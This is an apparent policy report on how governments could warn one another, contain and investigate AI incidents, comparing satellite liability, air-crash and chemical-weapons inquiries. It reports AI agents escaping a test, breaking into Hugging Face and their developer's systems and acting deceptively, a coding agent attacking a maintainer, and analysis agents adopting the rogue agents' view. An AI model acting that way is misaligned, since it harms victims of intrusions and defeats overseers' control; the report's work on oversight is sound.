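On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval reconnaissance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canadian and American teams searched for the debris for months, which cost Canada nearly C$14 million.

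Both countries were parties to the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects. It makes a state that launches an object absolutely liable for damage on the ground, so a victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Canada claimed about C$6 million in 1979. In April 1981, three years after the crash, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about a fifth of what Canada had spent. The settlement contains no finding of fault, and the Soviet Union never conceded that it was legally liable. Canada's claim remains the only one that a state has formally brought under the convention.

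The convention did little in the first days because it is about paying for damage. Canada complained in its claim that the Soviet Union had not warned it about the falling reactor and had answered its questions late and incompletely, which had made the search more expensive. Absolute liability doesn't seem to have encouraged openness in this case.

A no-fault rule would help even less when nobody knows whose AI system did the damage, because it removes the argument about negligence and state control but still requires technical attribution. The United States had tracked Cosmos 954 from orbit, and there was never any doubt about who had launched it. For AI agents on hijacked servers, attribution can take weeks. But if a company had admitted an accident, its government could settle as Moscow did, by paying without accepting the victim's legal case.

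### Reporting duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires the developers it covers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the specific deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a developer has two days to make a first report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

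The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July 2026, so even a two-day deadline would have let it report as late as 22 July, a day after its public statement. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the Act doesn't require the office to alert governments outside the EU. These rules can help regulators learn from an incident, but a hospital in Brazil or Japan would be unwise to rely on them for a warning.

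Most of the reporting duties also begin only after harm occurs. Gomez and colleagues found that all four kinds of serious incident in the Act require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Under California's SB 53, even the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The only trigger they found that doesn't require confirmed harm is also in SB 53, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Reporting rules that require harm are a problem when weights are stolen, because the developer usually can't see what the thief does with them and so can't know whether harm has occurred.

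The wording "serious and irreversible" is also a problem, because a company's lawyers could argue that nothing irreversible happened if the hospitals are back on their computers after four days and the power returns within hours.

### Eight criteria, applied to the hospitals

An assessor applies the eight escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues in order and reaches one of three results: escalate (governments must coordinate), alert (governments should share information or offer help), or discard. The table applies the criteria to the intrusions at hospitals and power companies on the second day, when nobody knows who is responsible.

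| Criterion | Answer on day two |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause the event? | Probably, judging by the logs |
| 2. Is the event in scope? | Yes, unless a member's law excludes military operations and it suspects one |
| 3. Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control? | Unknown, since only the developer could say |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Yes, so the cases in all the countries count as one |
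| 5. Is there recognised harm, and is it at least "severe", level 4 out of 5? | There is harm; whether it reaches level 4 may depend on whether patients die |
| 6. Does containment require several countries? | Yes |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Not so far |
| 8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere? | Yes, if other power grids use the same equipment |

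The result is "escalate" at level 4 and "alert" at level 3, no matter who was behind the intrusions. The developer could trigger escalation sooner by admitting that it had lost control of a model, because meeting the third criterion means escalation regardless of harm.

The team tried the criteria on ten incidents, mostly real ones, and classed five for escalation, two for an alert and three for discard. One of the alerts concerned a coding agent that had publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work. The criteria gave a usable result although nobody had identified the agent's operator or even the model. That is encouraging, though one small incident doesn't prove much.

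The first two criteria can still make the response depend on the incident's origin. The assessors discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Early in a crisis, AI involvement may be unconfirmed only because nobody has looked into it yet. The assessors also discarded a case of military targeting as out of scope. The framework proposes no exclusions of its own but accepts those in existing law, so a government that suspected a foreign cyber command could call the hospital attack a military matter and leave the procedure, while its ally, suspecting criminals, stayed in. A coalition could close both gaps by treating "we don't know yet" as a yes when deciding whether to send a warning, then checking again whether the criteria are met before taking stronger action.

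### Agreeing on containment in advance

Governments that receive a warning still have to decide what to shut down. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements that fix the main obligations in advance and leave modules for each kind of crisis. They also recommend red lines that would activate particular measures. Their model is an American-led draft on cutting hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. The draft existed for years before governments were ready for it, and in 2016 they adopted an agreement as the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues also want the public institutes that test AI models to have a formal role in a crisis, and they want governments to define beforehand which conditions give officials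 emergency powers.

Past crises suggest that coalition members would do better to adopt at least the warning duty and the least burdensome containment steps before an incident, rather than leave them in draft. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19, and conclude that crises with contested origins, where states can blame each other, are among the least likely to produce agreement. They expect an AI crisis to create a brief opportunity for cooperation. If nobody knew who had caused the crisis, that opportunity might never come, and a draft that still needed signatures would be of little use.

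Gruetzemacher sorts containment for a loss of control into three classes by how far it reaches. Class 0 stays within a single data centre, for instance isolating a system or using an automatic kill switch. Class 1 affects shared infrastructure, such as a cloud region or part of a national network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. He generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false positive would be so damaging.

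A coalition that can't yet tell an accident from a system that resists control doesn't know whether to lift a measure quickly or keep it in place, so it has to choose a default. Suppose that keeping a measure for another day costs h, and that lifting it too early costs R if the system is resisting. With q as the probability of resistance, members should keep the measure as long as

q > h / R

If R is 20 and isolating one data centre costs 1 a day, the members should keep it isolated unless q is below 5%. If closing a cloud region costs 8 a day, q has to be above 40% to justify keeping it closed. A protocol could therefore let Class 0 measures run until the members agree it's safe to lift them, and let Class 1 measures lapse after a few days unless the members renew them. Each default gives some power to a stubborn member, but with Class 0 measures that member can only prolong a low-cost precaution.

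Gruetzemacher also wants every circuit breaker to disconnect by default if it fails or someone tampers with it. He suggests governments negotiate in advance how they would cut links between their infrastructures. But his framework leaves out detection, verification and the geopolitics of containment, so it doesn't address what members should do if they disagree about the class.

Some evidence suggests that governments need not settle every such disagreement before they prepare. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated the capabilities a government would need across a set of AI crises that included contrasting versions of each type of threat, such as intended and unintended. They then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, from avoiding any step that could backfire to insuring only against the worst cases. Joint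 international action and mobilising institutions ranked near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities decisive enough to stop the crisis, which favoured containing a deployed system.

These rankings are tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating itself, and gave each capability at most two ratings. If the rankings hold up, a state that fears accidents and one that fears attacks could fund much of the same preparation. The pilot also suggests that partial preparation may not help much in a loss of control, because some of those scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities and none of the 12 had a substitute.

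Mengesha also proposes a way for governments and companies to check beforehand whether their plans fit together. Each would file with a public authority what it would do in a given scenario, what would trigger it and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps, such as a cloud company planning to wait for a government order when no ministry plans to issue one. The argument draws on climate cooperation experiments in which people who all wanted to avoid a disaster stopped contributing once they were unsure where the danger threshold lay, because each expected less from the others. These results favour a clear trigger, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

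### The Paris Call and the UN's proposal

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video, and several signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text calls rapid alert systems "essential", but its commitments are weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and earlier warning signs. They will also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadline, names no contact and lists no steps for governments.

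The developers made one firmer commitment, which was to have mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover tests like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped, because OpenAI was still running the models themselves. It wouldn't help with a copy running on someone else's machine.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its text adds verification to the urgent priorities. Companies on both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

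*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the four developers that had acknowledged break-ins by their models that year, two signed and two did not. The absence of the US and China matters more, since most of the leading developers are subject to one government or the other. OpenAI can promise to share alerts, but the US government has not promised to pass them on, or to let the company share them if officials consider the details secret.

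Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted independent oversight and more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. Xinhua reports that in a speech to the Security Council the next day, he also asked for agreement on common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

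A one-year deadline is plausible, given that the nuclear convention took five months. But its negotiators had the IAEA's guidelines and experts, and a disaster that everyone could measure. AI has no comparable agency, and Guterres will not be there to push for one, because he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

### Slow harms and false alarms

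Triggers built around a single event miss harm that accumulates. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm has no start date and crosses no border, because it occurs everywhere at once. Counting it as an incident would set off the alarm permanently, but excluding it would mean nobody investigates. They suggest monitoring the normal rate and reporting any abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud. That requires companies to measure the same thing in the same way, which they don't yet do.

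Small intrusions that add up are a more pressing gap for a coalition worried about a dangerous incident. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents were leaving notes on a German wiki and uploading malicious files to RubyGems. Each alone looked like spam or ordinary crime, and neither would have come near SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage. EU rules require financial firms to add up related computer failures with the same root cause, and Gomez and colleagues' fourth criterion does the same for AI. Somebody would still have had to see both events to connect them. The victims had no reason to talk to each other, so the contact office in each country would need to collect minor reports too.

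Warning others before blame is settled means more false alarms. Suppose a country's contact office receives 1,000 reports a year, ten of them about something serious. If its rule for issuing warnings catches nine of these ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the office sends about 59 warnings, of which only 15% are real. Acting on such a warning makes sense if the benefit in a real case is at least six times the harm in a false one. Checking a network for a list of stolen passwords easily passes that test, but closing a cloud region probably doesn't. It seems best to send warnings freely and to require more evidence for each more disruptive step.

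Even warnings that are easy to issue lose their value if recipients stop reading them, and more than one a week may be too many. Mengesha worries that false positives will damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards. Graded warnings and a prompt all-clear would help. In June 2008, Slovenia shut down its Krško nuclear plant after a coolant leak and sent an alert through a European system created after Chernobyl. Nothing had escaped into the environment, and the alarm was over by the next day. Austria's main complaint was that neighbouring countries had received a form mistakenly describing the event as an exercise.

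### When containment hurts one member most

A measure can be worth taking whoever caused the incident and still leave the member that carries it out worse off. Suppose the agents are running in data centres in one small country. Shutting down the data centres would cost that country 10 units and save each of five allies 3. The group would gain 5 overall, but the host would lose 10, which gives it a strong reason to question the evidence. If each ally pays the host 2, the host breaks even and each ally is still ahead by 1.

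Nobody will negotiate such payments well during an emergency, so the protocol should set the formula in advance. Members could pay from a common fund at once and recover the money later if someone is found responsible. This would keep the most useful part of the satellite convention, payment without proof of negligence, and would also work when the culprit is unknown. It would have helped South Africa in 2021, when the governments that benefited from its warning left it to bear the losses from the flight bans. A host might exaggerate its costs or neglect its security because others will pay, but covering most of the loss instead of all of it would reduce both risks.

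A shutdown can also cause harm that money can't repair. If it cuts off a hospital's records, patients may die in the country that took the precaution. Gruetzemacher argues for investing beforehand in backup power, food and medicine supplies, partly because leaders who expect manageable harm will be more willing to authorise a shutdown. A coalition should prioritise investment in the members that the agreed measures would hurt most.

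### Governments that sign and stay silent

No protocol can make a government report what it wants to hide. The nuclear convention had been in force for three decades when the ruthenium appeared, and nobody admitted responsibility. An AI accident may be easier to hide, because it would leave no radioactive dust for neighbouring countries to detect on their air filters.

The best remedy is probably a system that doesn't depend on the responsible party. The health regulations let the WHO start with a newspaper article or an internet post and then ask the government to respond. An AI protocol could likewise accept warnings from victims, cloud companies and outside researchers, who together discovered most of what the public knows about OpenAI's agents. It could then give the developer's home government 24 hours for a first answer. "We are checking" should be acceptable, since an honest American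 official would have known no more than that on 17 July 2026. A government that didn't answer would breach a clear duty, whether or not its company had done anything wrong.

A government should also find it harder to justify refusing to answer a simple question than refusing to open a laboratory, but this adds only a little pressure, and none on states outside the protocol. If the Paris signatories built such a system without the United States and China, their hospitals could warn one another about stolen passwords within a day, but the signatories would still have to ask Washington or Beijing for the developer's transcripts.

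## Investigators that both sides can accept

The United States or China might show a developer's transcripts to investigators it had helped choose, even if it would never show them to its rival. Air safety boards, chemical weapons inspectors and UN teams have all sought similar access from governments under suspicion, with mixed success.

The table compares five arrangements. Annex 13 of the 1944 aviation convention governs air accident investigations. The OPCW, the international chemical weapons watchdog, has run two teams on Syria, one to establish facts and one to attribute responsibility. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks in any country that lets them in. The nearest AI example is the investigation that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, carried out at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

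| | Annex 13 | OPCW fact-finding | OPCW attribution | UN Secretary-General | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the team? | The country where the crash happened | OPCW director-general | OPCW director-general | Secretary-General, from a roster that states nominate | OpenAI invited it |
| Who can stop it? | The same country | The host, by refusing entry | OPCW members, by a vote | The host, by refusing entry | OpenAI, by ending access |
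| What access can it compel? | Wide at home, little abroad | Little in practice | Little in practice | None | None |
| May it name a culprit? | No | No | Yes | No | OpenAI had already admitted its role |
| Who sees the evidence? | Investigators and the countries involved | Inspectors and approved laboratories | The team and approved laboratories | The team and approved laboratories | Three investigators |
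| How long did it take? | 15 months for MH17 | 11 months for Douma (2018) | 3 years from the attacks to the first report | 26 days for Ghouta (2013) | 4 weeks |

### Air accidents

The sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings about blame or liability to be separate from the investigation. A pilot or manufacturer can therefore explain a mistake with less fear of helping a prosecutor.

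The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, but other countries have a right to take part. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* lists these as the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. A country that lost many citizens may also send an expert to visit the site and see the facts that the lead country releases. The lead country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months. A chart in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, includes a stage at which participating countries comment on a draft. If the investigators reject a country's comment, that country can have it printed with the report but can't block publication.

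Applied to AI, these rules would let the developer's home country take part in an investigation but not control it. If an American company's AI agents damaged hospitals in France, France would lead the investigation and the United States would take part as the country of design. If the agents damaged hospitals in six countries, those countries would first have to choose a leader, and they would do better to agree beforehand on a rule for choosing one.

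The country leading an investigation may also be the suspect. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days and then led the investigation into its own military's mistake. Canada and Ukraine rejected the final report as inadequate. Even ordinary accidents often have no published final report. CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest* cites an airline industry figure that only 48% of accidents since 2018 had one.

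In March 2026 ICAO's council amended Annex 13 to deal with conflicts of interest. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that some countries had ended safety investigations without a final report when the cause was a deliberate act. The amendment makes clear that they must finish these investigations. It also deletes the word "available" from a rule on access to evidence, because authorities could read that word as permission to withhold sensitive data. New guidance encourages a country with a conflict of interest to delegate the investigation, or to invite ICAO or other countries to observe. According to ICAO, the changes will apply from 23 November 2028.

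But delegation is still voluntary, so a government in Iran's position could investigate itself again. An AI agreement could prevent this by making delegation automatic whenever the lead country's own government or developer is under suspicion.

### The two MH17 investigations

Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Dutch Safety Board after flight MH17 came down over Ukrainian territory in July 2014. The board sent three investigators to Kyiv the day after the crash and took over a few days later. Its *Crash MH17, 17 July 2014* mentions a memorandum between the two governments and a separate agreement between their investigation agencies. According to its *Questions and answers concerning the investigation into flight MH17*, the board would also examine why the aircraft was flying over a war zone.

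In October 2015 the board concluded that the warhead of a Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft. It placed the launch in an area of about 320 square kilometres, most of it under separatist control, but did not say who had fired. It also found that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close its airspace, which was awkward for the Ukrainian government, since it had delegated the investigation to the board.

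Russia rejected the result of the safety investigation, even though it had a representative in the investigation and could comment on the draft. Gulf Times quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister accusing the investigators of trying to "carry out political orders". The missile's manufacturer said its own tests ruled out a launch from separatist territory. Leaving out the culprit's name offered limited protection, since anyone could draw a conclusion from the weapon and the launch area.

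A separate body ran the criminal investigation, which could use intercepted phone calls and prepare charges. In May 2018 it traced the missile system to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk. The next day Australia and the Netherlands formally held Russia responsible. They brought their case to ICAO in March 2022, under an article that bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight, according to the American Society of International Law. In February 2023 the criminal investigators reported strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved supplying the missile system, but said they did not have enough evidence to prosecute anyone else.

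The safety board established what had hit the aircraft within 15 months, while the criminal investigators took almost four years to reach a finding that governments acted on. Keeping the two investigations separate seems to have worked. Choosing the Netherlands to lead both was more questionable, because 193 of the dead passengers were Dutch. Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) quotes Russia's complaint that the evidence came from "an interested party — the Netherlands". Russia might have rejected any investigator, but it would have had a harder time justifying that to undecided governments if the lead country had no victims.

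### Inspectors in Syria

The OPCW's fact-finding mission began in 2014 with the Syrian government's consent. On 7 April 2018, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. The mission's inspectors reached Damascus within a week, but shots fired at a UN security team delayed their first visit to the site until 21 April. In March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

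After a Russian veto ended the UN Security Council's team for attributing chemical attacks in Syria, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted in June 2018 to let its staff identify those responsible. The vote was 82 to 24, or 77% in favour, and the decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast. Russia objected that the organisation was taking over the Council's powers.

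Syria refused to let the new attribution team in, so the team worked from the fact-finding mission's files and samples, along with satellite images, interviews and expert analysis. In April 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote in the OPCW, which they had never done to any member before. The team later attributed the Douma attack to the air force as well, and in 2024 it blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in the town of Marea.

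Syria let in the fact-finders, who couldn't name it as responsible, but kept out the attribution team, which could. But the attribution team relied on evidence the fact-finders had collected, and a suspect who expects that has less reason to let anyone in. Syria kept receiving fact-finding teams after 2018, though often to investigate its own complaints about rebel attacks.

The UN Secretary-General's mechanism was much faster in one case, partly through luck. The General Assembly set it up in 1987, and any member state can ask for an investigation without a Security Council vote. Syria asked for one in March 2013, over an attack it blamed on rebels, and then spent months negotiating over which sites the experts could see. The experts had been in Damascus for three days when Ghouta was attacked with sarin. They reached the area on 26 August, despite sniper fire, and on 16 September reported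 "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets carrying sarin.

The UN experts had no authority to say who had launched the rockets. But they published the direction from which two of them had come, and outsiders immediately traced both paths back on a map until they met at a Syrian army base. Weapons analysts later estimated that one type of rocket couldn't have flown that far. Most experts still hold the government responsible, based on other evidence. Because the investigators weren't allowed to name a culprit, other people did so with less information.

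The experts' report was still useful. Eleven days after it came out, the Security Council unanimously ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons, in a resolution that blamed nobody for Ghouta. The threat of American air strikes had already pushed Syria to agree, so the report was not the main cause, but it established that someone had used sarin, which was all the resolution required. The equivalent for AI would be a finding that agents are still running in certain data centres, which would be enough to justify shutting them down.

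### Access or an answer

Which mandate is better depends on how likely each team is to get the developer's records and how often those records would let it identify the culprit. Suppose a fact-finding team has an 80% chance of getting the records, and the records have a 50% chance of making the culprit obvious to anyone who reads the report. Governments then learn who was responsible 40% of the time. An attribution team with the same records names the right party 90% of the time, but it has only a 30% chance of getting them, so it succeeds 27% of the time. The fact-finders are also much more likely to learn how the intruders got in, which hospitals need to know regardless of who was responsible.

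If the suspect treated both teams alike, giving each a 30% chance of getting the records, the fact-finders would reveal the culprit only 15% of the time, compared with 27% for the attribution team. The fact-finders' gentler mandate is therefore worth having only if it makes the suspect more likely to grant access. A coalition could start with fact-finding and agree in advance on a date after which, if the records haven't arrived, a separate team will name a culprit from whatever evidence exists. This is roughly what happened in Syria, although there it took four years and wasn't planned.

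The deadline gives a guilty suspect less reason to cooperate with the fact-finders, because it knows that an accusation may follow. An innocent suspect has more reason to cooperate, so the trade-off seems worthwhile, provided that suspect can produce its records without revealing its secrets.

### Proposals for a cyber attribution body

Researchers and companies have long wanted a permanent body to investigate cyberattacks. The best-known proposal is *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a Microsoft-funded report by Davis and colleagues at RAND. It proposes a global consortium of technical experts from universities and security companies, and specialists in law and policy. Governments would have no seats. A victim would ask for help and hand over its logs, and the consortium would publish its finding, evidence and methods so that others could check them.

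In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an independent organisation that would bring together the public and private sectors, investigate cyberattacks by states and share the evidence publicly. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had suggested a council of states for the same purpose.

None of these proposals has produced an accepted authority. The RAND consortium could have named culprits but could not have compelled anyone to provide evidence, so it would have depended on the victim's logs and whatever security companies had seen. The evidence that decides hard cases often comes from intelligence agencies, which are reluctant to show it even to allies. Governments with such agencies also want to choose when to make accusations, and a public finding from outsiders would take that choice away.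 For instance, a finding that France had spied on an ally would embarrass both governments.

Independence from governments doesn't make a body neutral either. Many of the largest security companies are American and sell to the US government. The Chinese government would probably regard a consortium of them as an arm of the US government, whatever its charter said. Microsoft also had an interest in the outcome, because intruders often get in through flaws in its software and a finding about the attacker draws attention away from those flaws. In 2019 it helped fund the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, which documents the harm from attacks and collects other people's attributions. This work is useful, but it doesn't give governments a verdict they can act on.

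A body that investigates AI incidents would start from a somewhat better position than one that investigates cyberattacks, where the best evidence may be a spy's report that nobody can publish. The best evidence about an accident with AI agents is in the developer's transcripts, which investigators can read without exposing a human source, though they would still need access to the developer's premises.

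### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They first agreed with OpenAI on two days of work at its offices, from 29 to 31 July 2026. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted an estimated $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

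OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read came from the final week. That period excluded the agents' message boards in May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested one of the seven, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

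OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. According to a statement at the front, the report discloses any other removals that were important to the conclusions. The investigators couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could ask for data but not search the company's systems themselves.

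The extra visits changed the investigators' findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it added a broader set, for a total of roughly 1,300. During the first two visits, the investigators thought that a word the agents kept using meant a phase of a project. On the third, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had published after two days, they would have misdescribed who coordinated the agents.

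### Critics and investigators

The strictest critics say an investigation is not independent if the company chooses the dates, agrees the questions and edits the report. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that AI companies ignore safety practices that other industries follow. Inspectors can enter nuclear plants and aircraft factories even though their owners also have trade secrets, and she sees no reason to treat AI differently. The company's control had a precedent in METR's (2025) review of OpenAI's testing methods, which took place under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication.

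Outsiders can't check the result against the evidence. Simon (2026), a Microsoft security researcher, points out in *The Crowd in the Machine*, a study of the agents' behaviour, that the full transcripts are sealed and that people without access work from material others have selected, summarised and partly redacted. The investigation also did not explain why the models behaved this way. The Decoder describes an earlier METR proposal for root-cause investigations, which would let outsiders search the training data and would ideally include retraining models without parts of it. The investigators did neither at OpenAI.

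The investigators reply that they got far more access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI gave them complete reasoning records, let them question nine researchers and widened their access each time they found a problem. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent". The published report gives them considerable support, because it contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents had attacked. It also impressed thezvi (2026), who had found OpenAI's own account disappointing and who thought, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, that the outside report answered questions OpenAI had left open. The outside report at least described the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, which OpenAI's own report did not include, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

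One footnote supports the critics more strongly than their own writing does. In it, METR acknowledges that the investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators don't have this worry, because airlines can't decline an investigation.

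In the summer of 2026, there was mostly no other access to be had. Fortune (2026) reports that two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI after the attack whether it knew of similar cases and that, according to one of them, the company refused to answer. On balance, the investigation is good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of how well OpenAI had supervised them, which is what a foreign government would mainly want to know.

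### Who reads the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take a person reading 300 words a minute about 27 working years. The investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

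GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The analysis agents missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case they did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators found no sign that the model was lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out. They also found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, and subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

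Air accident investigators have begun to face a milder version of this problem. In May 2026 an expert panel started work on guidance for their use of AI, according to ICAO (2026). For an AI incident, a coalition should at least require that a model from an unrelated developer read the same records. A Chinese model and an American one would be a natural pair, and people could concentrate on the passages where their readings differ. Both models may still miss the same things if their developers trained them on similar data.

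### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Neither the American nor the Chinese government would accept an arrangement like OpenAI's from the other country. Three investigators from American organisations, invited by an American company and relying on that company's model, could not convince China that the company was not at fault. Washington would be just as unconvinced if a Chinese institute cleared a Chinese laboratory.

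Governments could appoint the team from a roster like the one the UN Secretary-General keeps for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks. Each government would nominate experts before any incident, and any affected country could ask for an investigation. The United States and China could each strike a few names from a proposed team, and the chair would come from a third country with no victims and no suspected developer. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could set this up, as it did for chemical and biological weapons in 1987. The team would still need permission to enter a laboratory, so both governments would have to promise access beforehand.

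Any credible request should oblige the developer to preserve its logs and the model. The duty should cover everything from the first sign of trouble to the end of containment, so that the developer doesn't choose the dates. OpenAI kept its research model, but in a form that outsiders couldn't test. A company could ask the team to leave a passage out of its report, but a neutral reviewer would decide, and the report would mark every omission and give the reason.

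**Secure access to models.** Investigators can study how a model behaves without taking its weights away. They could write tests for the developer to run in a sealed room while they watch. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows something similar, called managed access. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. Negotiators wrote this rule mainly for a type of inspection that no state has requested, so it is a weaker precedent than it looks. Third-country experts might read the raw transcripts, while their American and Chinese colleagues see only the passages that support each finding. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests unreleased American models. Foreigners have much less experience of doing this in China.

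On a team drawn from both sides, an expert's signature is the strongest evidence when it goes against the expert's own side. Suppose a finding against a Chinese laboratory is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that an American expert would sign it 95% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, while a Chinese expert would sign it 60% and 5% of the time. The American's signature alone would raise the probability that the finding is true from 0.50 to 0.70, and the Chinese expert's alone would raise it to 0.92. But if the report needed both signatures, at least 40% of true findings would never be published. It would be better to follow Annex 13, aviation's international rules for accident investigation, and print any dissent with the report.

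Investigators from rival countries can work together for years. From 2009 to 2024, a UN panel with experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council monitored sanctions on North Korea. The experts often argued, but they regularly published evidence of violations, including thefts by North Korean hackers. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, while it was buying North Korean weapons. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries then formed their own monitoring team, without Russia or China. The new team can still publish evidence, but it has no member whose support for a finding would surprise Beijing.

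The OPCW's teams use the phrase "reasonable grounds", which gives a cautious government little help in judging whether its own threshold has been met. An AI report could give a separate probability for each step, for example 95% that a certain model wrote the commands, 90% that it ran on its developer's servers, and 30% that an employee ordered the intrusion. Governments with different thresholds could then disagree openly about what to do without disputing the report. Separate probabilities would be much more informative than a single verdict, since the first two could be close to 100% while the third, on which sanctions depend, stayed low.

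The experts' probabilities need some basis besides intuition. OPCW laboratories test themselves with control samples whose contents the organisation knows, and an AI team could do the same by planting altered transcripts among copies of the real ones. If its readers caught 45 of 50 planted alterations, the team could estimate that they had also missed about a tenth of the real ones. If the OpenAI investigators missed the same share, the true number of transcripts with falsified entries would be about 107, compared with the 96 they detected. This optimistically assumes that real falsifications are no harder to spot than planted ones.

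Each government has some reason to agree to this design because its own developers may one day be falsely accused, and a report clearing them would be far more convincing than a denial if a rival's expert had helped investigate. A government planning deliberate attacks would see only the risk, so the design will probably work for accidents but fail when the suspect is guilty. Even then, the coalition could learn more from a refusal than it can today, because protecting secrets would be a weaker excuse.

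The two governments could test a mixed team of investigators on a case with a known answer. OpenAI could remove its name from the Hugging Face records and give them to a team that hadn't followed the story, if one could be found. A Chinese developer would have to offer records of a comparable accident. The test would show how often the team named the wrong party and what each government would be asked to reveal, before either had to rely on the team's findings.

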